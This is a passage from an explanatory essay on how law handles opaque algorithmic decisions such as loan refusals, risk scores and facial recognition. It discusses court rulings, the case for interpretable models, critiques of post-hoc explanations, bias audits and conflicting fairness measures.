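| The company carelessly lost the evidence. | There is arguably no automatic presumption, because the company must disclose only what it has. | The judge may reduce the harm to the other side, but may not tell the jury to assume the worst. |
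| The company disclosed everything, but nobody can explain the failure. | The court presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows it is likely. | The claimant needs other evidence, unless the accident itself suggests negligence. |

A judge who found that the lender deleted its old model carelessly, but without bad intent, might bar the lender from relying on the reasons in its letter. That seems fair, since the lender made those reasons impossible to check.

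American discrimination law is stricter with a defendant that gives no explanation. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that if a worker presents basic evidence of intentional discrimination and the court believes it, an employer that offers no lawful reason loses. The reason must be specific enough for the worker to dispute, and "the model refused" probably isn't. But the employer only has to produce evidence of a reason. The worker must still prove that the reason is false, which is hard without access to the model.

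### Keeping opaque models out

Presumptions help only people who sue. France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, imposed a restriction that protects people before any lawsuit. In decision 2018-765 DC (2018), it considered a law allowing public bodies to make more decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm. A group of senators objected that an official could not know in advance what rules a self-learning algorithm would apply.

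The Council upheld the law but interpreted it strictly. The official in charge must understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in terms they can understand, how it was applied to them. The Council therefore held that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. An agency also can't rely solely on an algorithm whose working principles it has to keep secret.

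If a French agency used the loan formula, it could refit the weights every year as long as its staff checked and approved the new ones. A large neural network with fixed weights doesn't revise its own rules, so the specific ban does not cover it. But the agency might still be unable to give the detailed explanation, and the Council's reasoning would then seem to exclude the network too.

This approach spares people from having to prove anything about a model nobody understands. Its weakness is the word "solely", because an agency can avoid the rule by having an official approve each result. Uber's drivers in Amsterdam succeeded partly because the company couldn't show that its human reviewers had done much more than approve results. The decision also does not restrict private lenders. And a human who replaces the model may be no easier to understand, as the stockings experiment suggests.

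In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist whom the judge admitted as an expert in *Flores*, propose a stricter rule for criminal justice. Police, prosecutors and courts should use only "glass box" AI, which people can fully understand, unless the government can justify an opaque system with strong evidence. In their view, courts have tolerated secrecy largely because they wrongly assume that opaque systems are more accurate.

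They also point out that criminal records contain many errors, which people can catch more easily if they understand the model. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, found a mistake in the answers behind his high COMPAS score after the parole board refused to release him. He could not show how much it affected the score because the weights were secret. With the loan formula, anyone can work out that wrongly recording a short history takes 40 points off this applicant's score.

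The proposal is most convincing for risk scores, which use a limited number of facts about a person. It is harder to apply to facial recognition, because nobody has a short formula for what makes two faces match. A general ban could also exclude evidence that would help an innocent defendant. Making the glass box a right that the defendant could waive would largely avoid that problem.

### Requiring a model that people can read

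In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that companies making important decisions should use models people can understand from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be a copy of it, so a simpler one must be wrong about some cases.

Her argument depends on how many good models the data allow. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f*, and *L*\* the lowest error any available model achieves. The models that are nearly as good as the best are those with

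*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a model that people can read. This is often true when outcomes are hard to predict, because a complicated model then has little reliable detail to pick up. But it isn't guaranteed, and finding the readable model can take a lot of computing.

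The best evidence comes from tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Rudin describes a model of reoffending, built from Florida records, that predicts an arrest within two years if the person:

- is a man aged 18 to 20
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- has more than three prior offences

The simpler model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses far more information, although both were wrong about roughly a third of people. Anyone can also see the simpler model's legal problem, which is that it treats young men differently from young women. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team found that readable models of home loan risk came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of neural networks.

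A readable model can also reveal a dangerous pattern. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published one that predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as more complex methods. In their model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, because hospitals had been giving asthma patients more intensive care and fewer of them died. A hospital that sent these patients home as low-risk could have killed some of them. The researchers could find and remove the pattern because they could see each factor's effect.

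These results do not show that readable models always match the best ones. On many tabular datasets, the most accurate methods combine hundreds of decision trees, which are about as hard to read as a neural network. Losing one percentage point of accuracy also matters to a lender with a million applicants, because it means 10,000 more mistakes.

"Equally accurate" can also hide a change in who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose 100 past borrowers had low incomes and short histories but lived outside the postcode group, and 50 of them defaulted. The lender could replace its formula with a simpler rule that refuses everyone with a low income and a short history:

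| Model | Decision on the 100 borrowers | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Current formula | Lends to all of them | 50 loans to people who default |
| Simpler rule | Refuses all of them | 50 refusals of people who would have repaid |

The two models agree about everyone else, so they are equally accurate. The simpler rule ignores postcodes, which might end the discrimination claim, but it still refuses the original applicant and now refuses 100 other people. The lender may like the change, because a default usually costs more than the interest it loses by refusing a good borrower.

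Readable models are much less competitive for images and language. In 2019, Rudin and others built a neural network that identified birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and it was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Other researchers later showed that the network could treat two patches as similar when people saw no resemblance. No short formula comes close to a language model at understanding a long letter from an applicant. A lender could use a language model to extract the applicant's income and credit history from documents, then apply a readable formula to them. The applicant could check the extracted facts against the documents, although nobody could fully explain why the model got one wrong.

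Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute for readable models. They call such explanations "fool's gold" and make three criticisms:

- They are not unique, since several can fit the same decision. Bordt and colleagues make the same point.
- They are not sincere, because the program that produces them doesn't report the reasons that actually led to the decision.
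- They come after the fact, so they did not guide the decision.

Babic and Cohen argue that people therefore can't rely on these explanations to plan what to do next, to learn the real reasons, or to decide whether anyone deserves blame. Their argument is persuasive against a lender that offers only a SHAP chart, but less so against an expert who reruns the stored model with a different postcode, because the rerun shows directly what the model would have decided.

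Rudin and Garrett regard the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its readability as largely a myth in fields such as criminal justice. Babic and Cohen think it is real in some cases, including in medicine, and that people should acknowledge it instead of pretending that a post-hoc explanation removes it. A patient might reasonably prefer an opaque model that finds more tumours.

Readable models may be as accurate as opaque ones in some fields but not in others. A lender can fit one of each to the same data and publish the difference in accuracy. If there is hardly any, the lender has little excuse for using the opaque model. If the difference is large, a legislator or judge at least knows how much accuracy would be lost by requiring a readable model. An independent analyst should repeat the comparison, because a lender that prefers the opaque model has no reason to look hard for a good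 readable one.

### Judging a model by its results

A clinical trial can test whether a model works even if nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions. Babic, Cohen and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that health regulators should emphasize well-designed clinical trials more than explanations.

An English case shows that the law may require a public body to check for bias. South Wales Police used cameras to compare faces in public places with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned, sued. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on several grounds. One was that the police had breached their duty to promote equality by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

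The court held that the police could not meet their own duty by relying on the manufacturer's assurance that it had trained the software on a balanced range of faces. The manufacturer kept the details confidential, which the court accepted might make commercial sense, but an expert for Bridges could not judge the software without knowing more about the training data. The court did not find that the software was biased.

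According to the police's own figures, about 82% of the alerts for women were wrong, compared with 66% for men. But these percentages did not measure how often the system wrongly flagged a woman who walked past, because the police deleted the data of everyone it didn't flag. The deletion protected people's privacy but made it impossible to measure bias from those deployments.

A controlled test can avoid that problem. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the same force's facial recognition software on volunteers. At the match threshold the police used, differences in false matches between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. A test result therefore applies only to the settings tested.

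People can also disagree about which results to compare. Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and we somehow know who would default:

| Result | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who would default | 400 | 200 |
| People refused | 400 | 200 |
| Refused people who would default | 200 | 100 |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 33% (200 of 600) | 12.5% (100 of 800) |

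The lender can correctly say that its refusals are equally reliable in both groups. A good borrower in group X can also correctly say that the lender is more than twice as likely to refuse them as a good borrower in the other group. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS had the same argument about Black and white defendants. Researchers then proved that if the groups' underlying rates differ, no imperfect model can make every such measure equal across the groups. A court or legislator has to choose which measure matters, and more testing won't settle that choice.

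Lenders also rarely have all the numbers in the table, because they don't find out whether people they refused would have repaid. They could lend to a random sample of those people to find out, but this costs money. Comparing refusal rates is easier and may be enough to start a disparate impact claim.

Audit requirements depend on enforcement. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the rules let employers decide whether their tools were covered.

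### The person behind the average

Even an honest audit gives a refused applicant little to act on. In the table, half the refusals are mistakes, but an applicant can't tell from this whether theirs was one of them. Nor can they learn whether the lender recorded their credit history wrongly or what they would have to change to get a loan. An error in a single file barely affects an average, as the DNA software in New York showed. Publishing error rates also wouldn't satisfy Regulation B or the GDPR, which both require information about the person's own case.

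American employment law also does not excuse an unfair step in a selection process because the overall results are good. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates for promotion failed more often than white candidates. It then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" was no defence against the Black candidates who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals as well as groups. A lender with equal refusal rates could face a similar argument about its postcode rule.

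If nobody can explain a refusal, the most useful remedy for the applicant may be a new decision. The French Constitutional Council required agencies to decide appeals without relying only on the algorithm, and the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. A loan officer who reads the bank statements could notice the wrong credit history or a wealthy guarantor, and give reasons the applicant can challenge. This works only if the officer has the time and authority to override the model. The lender should record how often officers do so.
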